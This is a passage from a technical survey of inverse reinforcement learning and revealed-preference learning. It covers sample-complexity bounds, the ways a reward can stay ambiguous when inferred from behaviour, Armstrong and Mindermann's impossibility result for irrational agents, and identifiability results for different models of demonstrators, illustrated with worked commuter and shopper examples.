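P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ζ)).

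This has exactly the form of a model of an agent with reward θ·φ who prefers better paths exponentially more. Fitting it by maximum likelihood also leads to feature matching, because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each θᵢ is the demonstrated total of feature i minus the predicted total. The two totals are equal at the best fit, so the learner achieves the expert's value under any true weights, as before. Ziebart and colleagues note that the number of demonstrations needed for accurate totals again grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

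The 2008 method handles random transitions only approximately, by assuming that they have little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed that assumption by maximising only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent has seen so far. The solution is the familiar maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, derived from the feature totals alone. They also proved that this model gives a forecaster the smallest worst-case penalty when an adversary can choose any behaviour with those totals. The forecaster knows the transitions and the feature totals, and incurs a penalty of −log p whenever the agent takes an action to which the forecast gave probability p.

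For the commuter who switches at every step, the maximum-causal-entropy policy is the third row of the earlier table. The fitted weight for Work is 0.12 higher than the one for Home, which describes a person who moves almost at random with a slight preference for Work. This policy and the commuter's have the same value under any weights on Home and Work, but the fitted policy has a 53% chance of switching at Home and 47% at Work, while the commuter always switches. Adding a feature for trips would help, but no finite weight would match the commuter exactly, because the model always leaves some chance of staying.

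So the weights are multipliers that make the totals match. They are also the demonstrator's preferences if the demonstrator is a maximum-causal-entropy agent that cares about a weighted sum of these features. Even then, the data fix the commuter's two weights only up to a shared constant. The size of the weights is also hard to interpret, because a large weight could mean that the person cares a lot or that they are consistent. Doubling all the weights leaves the best policy the same but makes the predicted behaviour less random.

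This matters less for prediction. Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the model described each one with only 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. After the model was trained on a fifth of the trips, its most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4% when always predicting the fastest route.

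### Purchases, and a class too large to learn

Economists studied simpler choices with much less restricted objectives. Their observer sees the prices and budget a shopper faces each day, and what the shopper buys. The shopper picks the affordable bundle of goods with the highest utility. There are no states or transitions, but the options change from day to day.

Researchers in this field first asked whether any utility function could explain a set of purchases. Afriat showed in the 1960s that if a utility function that increases in every good can explain them, so can a concave, piecewise-linear one. Predicting new purchases is harder than explaining past ones. In *Learning from revealed preference* (2006), Beigman and Vohra studied prediction using statistical learning theory and found that the class of all shoppers with such utility functions is too large to learn.

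They measure size by the fat-shattering dimension. A class of functions shatters a set of inputs with margin η if each input can be given a threshold such that, for every way of labelling the inputs "high" or "low", some function in the class fits the labels. A function fits if its value at each "high" input is at least η above that input's threshold, and its value at each "low" input is at least η below it. The dimension at margin η is the size of the largest set that the class shatters with that margin, or infinity if there is no largest set.

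A shopper who buys tea and coffee at fixed prices shows how this can happen. However we label any number of different budgets between £10 and £20 as "mostly tea" or "mostly coffee", some increasing utility function fits all the labels, even if they alternate with every extra penny. This is because each purchase shows only that the shopper prefers it to cheaper bundles, and such comparisons can never contradict each other.

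This rules out any guarantee from a finite sample. Suppose an observer sees m purchases, and the budget for each is drawn at random from a set of 2m such budgets. At least half the budgets are still unseen after m purchases, and either answer for an unseen budget fits everything the observer knows. If a fair coin flip decided each answer, any prediction method would be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, however large m is. The result depends on allowing every distribution of prices and budgets. It would not hold for an observer who knew that only three budgets ever occur.

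Beigman and Vohra also found classes that can be learned from finite samples. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, describe one such class as utilities that meet a bounded-jump condition. Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Rational Behavior*, describe it as utilities that are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the output. In the tea and coffee example, a limit on how quickly purchases respond to the budget could mean that the shopper cannot swing from mostly tea to mostly coffee unless the budget changes by at least a pound. Then at most 11 budgets between £10 and £20 can take every pattern of labels.

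Such a limit is useful only if it is known. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) use it to calculate how many purchases a test needs to detect an irrational shopper, but they warn that the right limit may be hard to determine in practice.

### Linear utilities

Zadimoghaddam and Roth studied a much smaller class, in which the utility of a bundle is a weighted sum of the amounts of d goods. Each good is in limited supply, and the shopper buys the one with the most value per pound spent first, then the next, until the money runs out. Only the ratios between values affect these choices. If a shopper buys all the tea before any coffee when tea costs 1.2 times as much, they must value tea at least 1.2 times as much as coffee. If they buy coffee first when tea costs 1.8 times as much, that ratio is at most 1.8. An observer who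 has seen both purchases can predict which good the shopper will buy first unless tea costs between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as coffee.

The bound comes from keeping such an interval for every pair of goods. Let ε be the share of days on which the observer may predict wrongly. For each side of the interval, consider the range of price ratios that starts at the true value ratio and is just wide enough that purchases separating the two goods fall in it on ε/d² of days. One such purchase shrinks that side of the interval to within the range. The chance of seeing none in m days is (1 − ε/d²)^m, which is at most exp(−mε/d²). With about d² pairs to cover, the observer needs on the order of (d²/ε) log(d²/ε) purchases.

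Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to about d/ε. For ten goods and a 1% error rate, that is roughly 1,000 purchases instead of 92,000, ignoring constant factors. Their proof uses the fact that about d well-chosen purchases from the data are enough to reconstruct a rule that fits all of it. If that rule were wrong on more than a fraction ε of days, it would be unlikely to predict all the remaining purchases correctly. There are few enough ways to choose the d purchases that none is likely to produce a bad rule that fits the rest by chance.

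At least about d/ε observations are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose the right prediction is obvious except on a small share of days, a few times ε, and that each of those days tests the value of just one good. With much less data, an observer learns nothing about many of the goods and still guesses wrong too often.

The 1/ε here is not directly comparable with the 1/ε² for feature matching. For the shoppers, ε is the share of days with a wrong prediction, and the shopper never makes a mistake. In feature matching, ε is a shortfall in value, and the learner has to estimate averages from noisy demonstrations.

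The number of parameters again doesn't reliably predict how much data a class needs. Balcan and colleagues also consider a shopper who only wants goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. This utility has d parameters too, but the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with d, because a single bundle reveals all the proportions. Most purchases by a shopper with linear utility reveal only which goods the shopper prioritized.

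### The same setting and the right features

All these guarantees for shoppers apply to new days drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If tea never costs more than 1.2 times as much as coffee, an observer can predict purchases perfectly without knowing whether the shopper values tea 1.5 times or five times as much as coffee. That difference would matter if a tax tripled the price of tea, but the bounds don't cover that case. Balcan and colleagues show that an observer who can set the prices can determine a linear utility exactly from a number of purchases proportional to d and to the precision of the values in bits.

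Feature matching has the same limitation. Abbeel and Ng's theorem compares the learner and the expert on the same roads with the same traffic. If the right lane were closed, the weights learned from the polite driver would give the learner almost no reason to choose the middle lane over the left one, although the driver had a clear preference between them.

The bounds also assume that someone has already listed the right features. Abbeel and Ng argue that this is not very restrictive if the list is rich enough, and show that small omissions have a limited effect. Syed and Schapire show that if the best weighted sum of the features misses the true reward by up to ε_R per step, their guarantee allows a shortfall of at least 2ε_R/(1 − γ), however many demonstrations there are. Suppose each trip is worth 1 to the commuter who switches at every step. The closest reward based only on places is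 0.5 everywhere, which is off by 0.5 at every step, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 10, which is everything the commuter earns. The learner who tosses a coin once matches the commuter's total for every listed feature but earns 0.53.

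## 2016 to 2018: choosing the tasks, and demonstrators whose errors are unknown

An observer who can set a shopper's prices learns much more than one who can only watch. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) gave the observer a similar power in Markov decision processes. Their observer changes the environment and watches again, instead of watching more behaviour in the same environment.

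### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh count two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. When the reward depends only on the state, multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant everywhere gives an equivalent reward. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. They call this ambiguity representational. No experiment can remove it, but it is harmless because the optimal behaviour is the same whichever equivalent reward is used.

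The remaining ambiguity is experimental: it concerns rewards that agree in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may also be rewarding, but less so, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path allows it. By adding walls, the observer can find out how far away x has to be before the agent settles for y, which shows how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh don't ask the learner to recognise the special case of the zero reward, which fits any behaviour.

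The split is this neat only because the reward depends on the state alone. If rewards can depend on transitions, observing behavior in new environments can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions unless the discount factor changes too.

If rewards depend only on the state and the observer can choose any transitions, recovering the reward takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments for d states and an error of ε. The observer first runs a knockout tournament to find the best state, pairing up the states and letting the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates in each round. A second tournament finds the worst state. At every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a lottery that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where each state's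 reward lies between the two extremes. For a million states, the tournaments take about 40 environments, and three more are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Experimenters can rarely place an agent in any environment they like. For an observer who must choose from a fixed list, Amin and Singh propose repeatedly picking the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. This greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to nearly match its results. They tested the rule on 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. On average, the best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 on its worst square. Later researchers worked out rank conditions under which as few as two environments are enough.

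### A binary search over every place at once

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) added known rewards to the set-up. A person has the same private reward θ in every task, and each task adds a reward R that the learner knows. The person behaves optimally for θ + R. For a driver, θ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and R might reward parking the car. The known reward also fixes the units of θ. If a penalty of 0.3 per step is just enough to make someone leave the Café for Home, the Café is worth 0.3 more to them than Home. Only the added constant remains ambiguous, and setting Home to 0 removes it.

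If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find all the other values by binary search. It sets up an environment where the person can stay in a place forever or go Home forever, and adds a task reward R to each place. The person stays if the place's own value θ plus R is positive and leaves if the sum is negative. Suppose the Café is worth 0.3 and the Gym −0.6, and the learner knows only that both values lie between −1 and 1.

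| Demonstration | Added at the Café | Choice and remaining range | Added at the Gym | Choice and remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stays: 0 to 1 | 0 | Leaves: −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Leaves: 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Leaves: −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Stays: 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | Stays: −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Leaves: 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | Stays: −0.625 to −0.5 |

Each demonstration halves both ranges, so after n of them the midpoints are within 2⁻ⁿ of the true values. Four demonstrations bring the error below 0.1, and seven bring it below 0.01. In general, reaching an error of ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, whether there are two places or a million.

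This result depends partly on what counts as one demonstration. Each demonstration shows what the person would do from every place, so in a city with a million places it contains a million choices. The method also assumes that people respond to an added reward exactly as they respond to their own.

### When someone else sets the tasks

In the other version of the problem, the learner does not choose the tasks but proposes a policy for each one. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates what they would have done. Values are now discounted averages per step instead of totals. The number of unknown reward parameters, d, is the number of features for a linear reward, or one less than the number of places for a reward given as a table.

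The learner keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that might be correct and acts as if its centre, c, were the true one. Let x be the feature averages of the learner's policy and x⋆ those of the person's. The learner's policy is best for c + R, so (c + R)·(x⋆ − x) ≤ 0. After a mistake, the learner also knows that (θ + R)·(x⋆ − x) > ε. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(θ − c)·(x⋆ − x) > ε.

The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and encloses what remains in the smallest possible ellipsoid.

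Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, which contains every reward with entries between −1 and 1. The last one must still contain a ball of radius ε/4, because the cuts never remove a possible reward that is within ε/2 of the true one in every entry. The volume can therefore shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d, and dividing the logarithms gives

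number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

At ε = 0.1, this is about 1,100 mistakes for 10 parameters and 121,000 for 100.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can make any learner err on the order of d log(1/ε) times. The adversary asks about one parameter at a time and sets the task reward so that, given everything the learner knows, both answers are equally likely to be right. Each question halves the range for that parameter, and the adversary continues until a wrong answer would reduce the reward by less than ε. At ε = 0.1, this forces an average of 1.25 mistakes per parameter.

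The large gap between the two bounds comes from the ellipsoids, which include a lot of space that the learner had already ruled out. A learner could instead keep the exact set of remaining rewards and use its centroid. Any cut through the centroid of a convex set removes at least 37% of its volume, in any number of dimensions. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* that Gollapudi and colleagues used this rule for a closely related problem. Here, the same volume calculation gives at most about 2.2d log(4/ε) mistakes, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, although the centroid is harder to compute.

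| Unknown parameters | Mistakes an adversary can force | Most mistakes with centroids | Most mistakes with ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 80 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 125 | 800 | 121,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 million | 8 million | 21 trillion |

A learner that chooses its own tasks needs four demonstrations in every row. Counting comparisons instead of demonstrations makes the results easier to reconcile. With a million places, each chosen task reveals one comparison per place, so four demonstrations provide four million, while the adversary reveals them one at a time. In both cases, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Choosing the tasks only lets the learner collect many comparisons at once.

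A learner can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, without learning anything more about θ. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could lead to another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ in every entry. A learner that doesn't choose the tasks can't ensure that it reaches this point.

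The count also rises if the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies. Each demonstration then has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a trajectory from the beginning might never reach that state. Since one trajectory is a noisy sample, the learner averages a batch of them before each cut. The bound then grows as d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, with the same 1/ε² dependence as in feature matching.

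### Adding up the shortfalls

Counting mistakes gives a shortfall just above ε the same weight as a much larger one. Research on online inverse linear optimisation adds up the shortfalls instead. In each round, the learner sees a set of options, recommends one and then sees which one the expert prefers. There are no task rewards, and the learner sees the expert's choice even when its own was good enough. The weight vector and the options all have Euclidean length at most 1.

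The first bound on the total shortfall, from 2017, grew with the square root of the number of rounds, T. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) achieved a bound that grows as d log T, using a method whose computation per round does not grow with T, and also covered experts who sometimes choose badly. Two papers from 2026, one by Dewasurendra and one by Cai and colleagues, gave bounds proportional to d that hold for any number of rounds. In September 2026, Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* reduced the dependence on d to √d, but the constant in its bound was 2²¹, about two million, and its method was not guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. A month later, Gupta and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall stays below 13√d for any number of rounds. It moves its estimate towards the expert's choices,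 taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored, and drops the record of an earlier exploration once the estimate has moved far enough away.

No learner can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the expert gives each attribute a weight of 1/√d or −1/√d, and each round offers a choice between plus and minus one unit of a new attribute. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d with each mistake. Over d rounds, it loses √d on average.

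With 100 attributes, the total is therefore below 130 over any number of rounds, although a single recommendation can add as much as 2. The square root depends on the cap on the weight vector's length. If each weight can be as large as 1, as in repeated IRL, the vector can be √d times longer and the bound becomes 13d, so someone with many strong preferences is again harder to learn from than someone with many weak ones.

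Even if the total shortfall is finite, tiny shortfalls can continue forever. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) guarantees finitely many mistakes when the options consist of whole numbers.

### Every reward fits some planner

Most of these guarantees assume that the person chooses what is best for them. If someone goes Home whatever the bonus for staying out, the binary search estimates that every other place is worth almost −1, and each further demonstration brings the estimate closer to −1. They may hate every other place, or they may just go Home out of habit.

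Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. This is a much harder problem than having a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

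Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward it is given and always outputs π. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can ignore the reward there too. They therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, one that experiments may not be able to remove.

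Suppose a commuter always stays put, whether at Home or at Work. One possible explanation is that this person enjoys being at Work but can't get out of the door in the morning. The table lists this explanation first, followed by four others that predict exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Seeks reward, but never gets round to leaving Home | 1 per step at Work |
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for staying, 0 for switching |
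| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for staying, 0 for switching |
| Indifferent: always stays, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Reverses the sign of the reward, then acts like the first planner | −1 per step at Work |

How best to help the commuter depends on which explanation is correct. The first suggests giving them a lift to Work, the second leaving them alone, and the last keeping them away from Work.

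Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do by choosing wrongly. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the helper follows. Let D be the largest regret possible for any reward and any policy, and suppose it occurs with reward R and policy π′. If the helper follows some other policy π, its regret under R is the value of the best policy minus the value of π. If the true reward is −R instead, the helper's regret is at least the value of π minus the value of π′, both measured under R, because π′ beats π by that amount. These two amounts add up to D, so the helper's regret is at least D/2 under one of the two rewards.

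In the Home and Work world, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted reward ranges from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A helper that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't guarantee a regret below 10, however long it has watched the commuter.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual response to a result like this is that most of these explanations are silly and a learner should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior makes an explanation less probable the longer that program is.

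A short addition to the shortest program for any compatible pair makes it apply the planner to the reward, which gives the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into a planner that always follows it, and pairs that planner with a reward of zero. The result is the indifferent pair, whose program is only slightly longer than the original. The rational pair needs a similarly short addition, because its reward is "1 for doing what the policy does", and the anti-rational pair adds two minus signs. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible.

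Being close in complexity may not be enough to defeat the prior, because if each extra bit halves the probability, 20 extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely. So the argument also needs the sensible explanation to be clearly more complex than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but only conjecture it. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are errors and how large the errors are, for instance why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and even the same person's judgments change with the order of the questions. So the sensible explanation seems to need information that isn't in the behaviour.

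This is plausible, but it doesn't prove the point. Human behaviour is extremely complex, and the shortest program that generates it might contain the sensible explanation. If brains do combine something like a reward with something like a biased planner, the indifferent pair would have to be built from the sensible one and would be longer.

The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Replacing (p, R) with a pair that reverses both signs changes the program's length very little, and which version is shorter may depend on the programming language rather than the person. If a helper gives R and −R equal probability, every policy has an expected reward of zero, so the helper has no reason to prefer one policy over another. A learner therefore can't reliably infer from simplicity alone whether someone wants something or wants to avoid it. I think this is the more damaging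 result for IRL.

### Other priors, penalties and assumptions

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, and real brains have to decide quickly, so Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the argument with measures that also penalise slow programs. The argument still holds for the indifferent pair, which does not use the reward and runs as fast as the policy itself. The rational pair is slower, because comparing the actions requires running the policy once for each of them. The argument holds for this pair only if the planner can read the reward's program, find the policy inside it and run that policy directly.

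Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the result for a wider audience. Rohin Shah cautions in his introduction to the post that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method of favouring simple models, though he expects other methods to have similar trouble.

Readers of the post suggested penalising pairs that explain little. One proposal requires a simple reward and a planner that does much better than chance at obtaining it. This counts against all the silly pairs in the table. The indifferent planner has no reward to obtain, and the anti-rational and sign-reversing planners act against their own rewards. If a person has complicated habits, the rational pair's reward is just as complicated.

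But the same test can also reject the true explanation. If the commuter who stays put starts at Home and likes Work, they earn 0, while someone who tossed a coin at every step would earn 4.5. The test would discard the friend's explanation and accept "−1 per step at Work", for which staying at Home is perfect. Armstrong replies to such proposals that each one excludes some bad explanations but leaves many others, so a designer who keeps adding conditions ends up specifying the answer by hand. That may be too pessimistic, since a few general conditions could still remove most of the dangerous rewards, though nobody in the discussion shows that they do.

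Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested such assumptions experimentally in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This links the tasks but doesn't rule out reversed signs, so they added one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. If the learner knows those rewards, it can study the person's mistakes in those tasks first, then use what it finds to interpret the others.

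Their demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid, with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and giving in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each agent planned. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. The extra assumptions therefore avoid the impossibility proof, but in these experiments a slightly wrong model with exact planning still did better.

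A bias that the observer understands can even help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so their behavior reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward they prefer.

Mistaken beliefs raise the same difficulty as biases, because someone who walks away from the Café might dislike it or think it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends partial identifiability from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines which actions the agent might take in new situations when its past behaviour fits more than one such model.

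Observers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She might want to win the money, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She calls either way, but in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell the difference, as long as they knew which variable stood for the cards and which for Bob. Variable names might show this in a computer program, but with a human brain the observer would have to work it out.

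## From 2021: which rewards each type of demonstrator leaves undetermined

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to an observer who knows nothing about how a person turns goals into actions. Inferring the reward is much easier for an observer who knows this, and from 2021 onwards researchers worked out exactly what each of the three standard types of demonstrator leaves undetermined. Most of their results assume that the observer has unlimited data from a single environment and knows its transition probabilities and the discount factor.

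### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues studied the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with a reward that depends on the state and action. This demonstrator tries every action in every state it can reach, so the observer can learn the policy by counting. Taking logarithms of the policy formula shows that the reward must have the form

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ],

where v is the demonstrator's soft value function, which the observer doesn't know. The theorem is that every guess at v works. For any function v, this reward produces exactly the observed policy. To check this, put the reward into the soft Q-function with v as the value of the next state. The terms in v(s′) cancel and leave α log π(a | s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of this over the actions is v(s) + α log Σ_a π(a | s), which is just v(s) because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the soft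 Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the true value function for this reward, and the policy that follows from it is the observed one.

The compatible rewards therefore correspond one-to-one with the functions v, which have one free number per state. The economists' procedure for the noisy commuter used the same formula, choosing v to give the reference action zero reward. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the empty reward log π. Cao and colleagues note that treating the value function as constant amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

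v can take any values, however extreme. In the Home and Work world with α = 1, the true soft values are 12.41 at Home and 13.41 at Work. If the observer guesses 0 and 100 instead, the formula gives a reward of −90.3 for going to Work, 9.7 for staying there and 98.8 for leaving. The commuter still stays at Work 71% of the time, because leaving gives 89.1 more reward now but 90 less in future value.

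### Rewards on places alone

An observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the state can often do much better. The formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state. Subtracting the equation for a reference action a₀ from the equation for another action a removes both r(s) and v(s):

α [ log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) ] = γ ( E[ v(s′) | s, a ] − E[ v(s′) | s, a₀ ] ).

Only v is unknown here. Cao and colleagues show that these equations determine v up to a constant, and therefore the reward up to a constant, exactly when constant functions are the only ones whose expected next value never depends on the action. This is a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. The Home and Work world satisfies it, and the equations give v(Work) − v(Home) = 1, which is also the true difference in reward.

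The condition fails for someone who spends every day at the Office or the Café and every evening at Home or the Gym. We can learn whether they prefer the Office to the Café, and Home to the Gym, but not whether they enjoy the days more than the evenings. Adding c to the reward of both daytime places and subtracting c/γ from both evening places doesn't change the person's choices. They can't skip an evening, so the two changes always cancel over a day and the evening after it, since c + γ × (−c/γ) = 0.

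For deterministic worlds with rewards on states, Cao and colleagues turn this into a simple test. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The Office and the Café are linked because both can follow Home, but the Office and the Gym are not, because no place can lead to both. A 2018 paper by Fu and colleagues gave a similar condition but didn't say precisely what role the choice of actions plays. That role matters when transitions are random, because with only one action, links may connect every state even though nothing about the reward can be learned from behaviour.

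The answer can be unreliable even when the rank condition holds. Suppose the trains are so unreliable that setting off for Work gets the commuter there 51% of the time, while trying to be at Home gets them to Work 49% of the time. The rank condition still holds, but the log-odds of the two actions equal only 0.9 × 0.02 times the difference in value. An error of 0.01 in the estimated log-odds therefore shifts the estimated difference by 0.56, compared with 0.011 when the trains are reliable.

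### A known end date

A fixed horizon can also determine the reward, even if the reward depends on actions. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for deterministic worlds, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The reward must be the same function at every step, and the observer must know the value of the final state.

Suppose the noisy commuter makes only two moves and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The probabilities of the last move then depend only on the immediate rewards. Under the true reward, staying and switching earn the same in each place, so the commuter picks each half the time. Under the empty reward log π, the commuter would pick one of them 71% of the time, and under the reward that gives 9 for the trip to Work, a commuter at Home would almost always take it. The last move therefore rules out both of these rewards and shows how the actions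 in each place compare. The first move then shows how the places compare, because the commuter chooses Work 71% of the time and the only remaining explanation is that being at Work gives 1 more reward than being at Home.

This works only if the demonstrator can reach the other states in time. In a deterministic world, it is enough that the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and that the horizon is at least one step longer than the number of moves needed to reach the farthest state. For Home and Work, a horizon of two steps is enough. The person who alternates between days and evenings fails again, however long the horizon, because the places they could be at any given step are either all daytime places or all evening places.

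Magnac and Thesmar had found that a known final period does not identify payoffs by itself. Identification also depends on assuming that the reward stays the same over time. If the reward can change from step to step, there is again one free number per state at every step before the end. Few real demonstrators have a date after which they stop caring, so a result that relies on a final period probably applies better to games and contracts than to people's wider goals.

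### Ambiguity as a partition

Skalse and colleagues put results like these into a common framework. They treat a data source as a function from a reward to the data an observer would eventually have. Two rewards belong to the same group if they produce the same data. This partition of all possible rewards is the ambiguity of the data source, because the observer can find the right group but not the right reward within it.

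An application, such as computing the best policy, is also a function of the reward, and it groups together rewards that give the same result. The application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if each of the data source's groups lies inside one of the application's groups.

If we can compute one object from another, the computed object cannot distinguish rewards that the original does not. For example, a policy computed from Q-values contains no information about the reward beyond what the Q-values contain. One proof can therefore establish limits for many demonstrator models, including ones that nobody has proposed yet.

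### Redistribution over next states

One such limit arises when the reward varies with the next state, because the Q-function depends only on the average reward over possible next states. Skalse and colleagues call any reward change that preserves these averages an S′-redistribution, and prove that no other change leaves the Q-function the same.

Suppose the train to Work fails half the time and leaves the commuter at Home. The reward for setting off might be 1 on arrival and 0 after a failure, or 0 on arrival and 1 after a failure. Both average 0.5, so a commuter who wants to arrive and one who hopes the train will fail set off equally often, because they control only whether to set off. All three standard demonstrators choose according to Q-values, which include only the average, so their choices can't reveal the reward for each outcome. Transitions that never happen can have any reward,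 because they don't enter the average.

This ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, but people often care about outcomes. If 90% of a surgeon's patients survive, a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for survival and 9 for death. If nothing else depends on the outcome, both rewards lead to the same decision about whether to operate.

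### The three demonstrators compared

Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and redistribution over next states are the only sources of ambiguity for both noisy demonstrators. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the proof uses the fact that the most likely action in each state is always optimal. Dividing each action's probability by the largest one in that state and taking the logarithm gives β times the difference between the action's Q-value and the best Q-value. The rest of the argument is the same as for maximum causal entropy.

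In fact, one formula covers all three demonstrators if we average the reward over next states:

r(s, a) = g(s, a) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ].

The function v is free in every case. The demonstrators differ in how much the policy reveals about g.

| Demonstrator | What the policy reveals about g(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | It equals α log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | It equals (1/β) log( π(a \| s) / the largest probability in s ) |
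| Exactly optimal | It is zero for the actions taken and negative for all others |

The two noisy models leave equally many rewards consistent with the demonstrations, but not always the same ones. With β = 1/α and the same v, the maximum-causal-entropy model infers a lower reward than the Boltzmann model in states where the demonstrator spreads its choices across many actions, because the bonus for randomness already accounts for part of such a state's value.

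An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves much more of the reward undetermined. For the Boltzmann commuter with β = 1, g is −0.9 for staying at Home and −0.9 for leaving Work. For the optimal commuter, these values could be −0.001 and −1,000. An optimal policy shows which actions are worse but not by how much, so all four entries of the reward table can vary within limits set by inequalities. Skalse and colleagues call changes within these limits optimality-preserving transformations.

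An optimal demonstrator's behaviour contains little information. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. Unless some actions are tied, the demonstrator's complete behaviour shows only which of these policies is best, which takes 20 bits to record. A noisy demonstrator's policy in the same world takes 30 real numbers to specify.

Even this assumes that the optimal demonstrator sometimes takes each of the best actions. Suppose the commuter never goes to the Café. If they would sometimes go there when it was as good as Work, the Café must be worse. If they might always choose Work even if the two were equally good, the Café could be just as good, and even a reward of zero everywhere fits their behavior. Skalse and Abate show that with any other rule for breaking ties, the observer can't always identify which policies are optimal.

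### What each kind of data is good enough for

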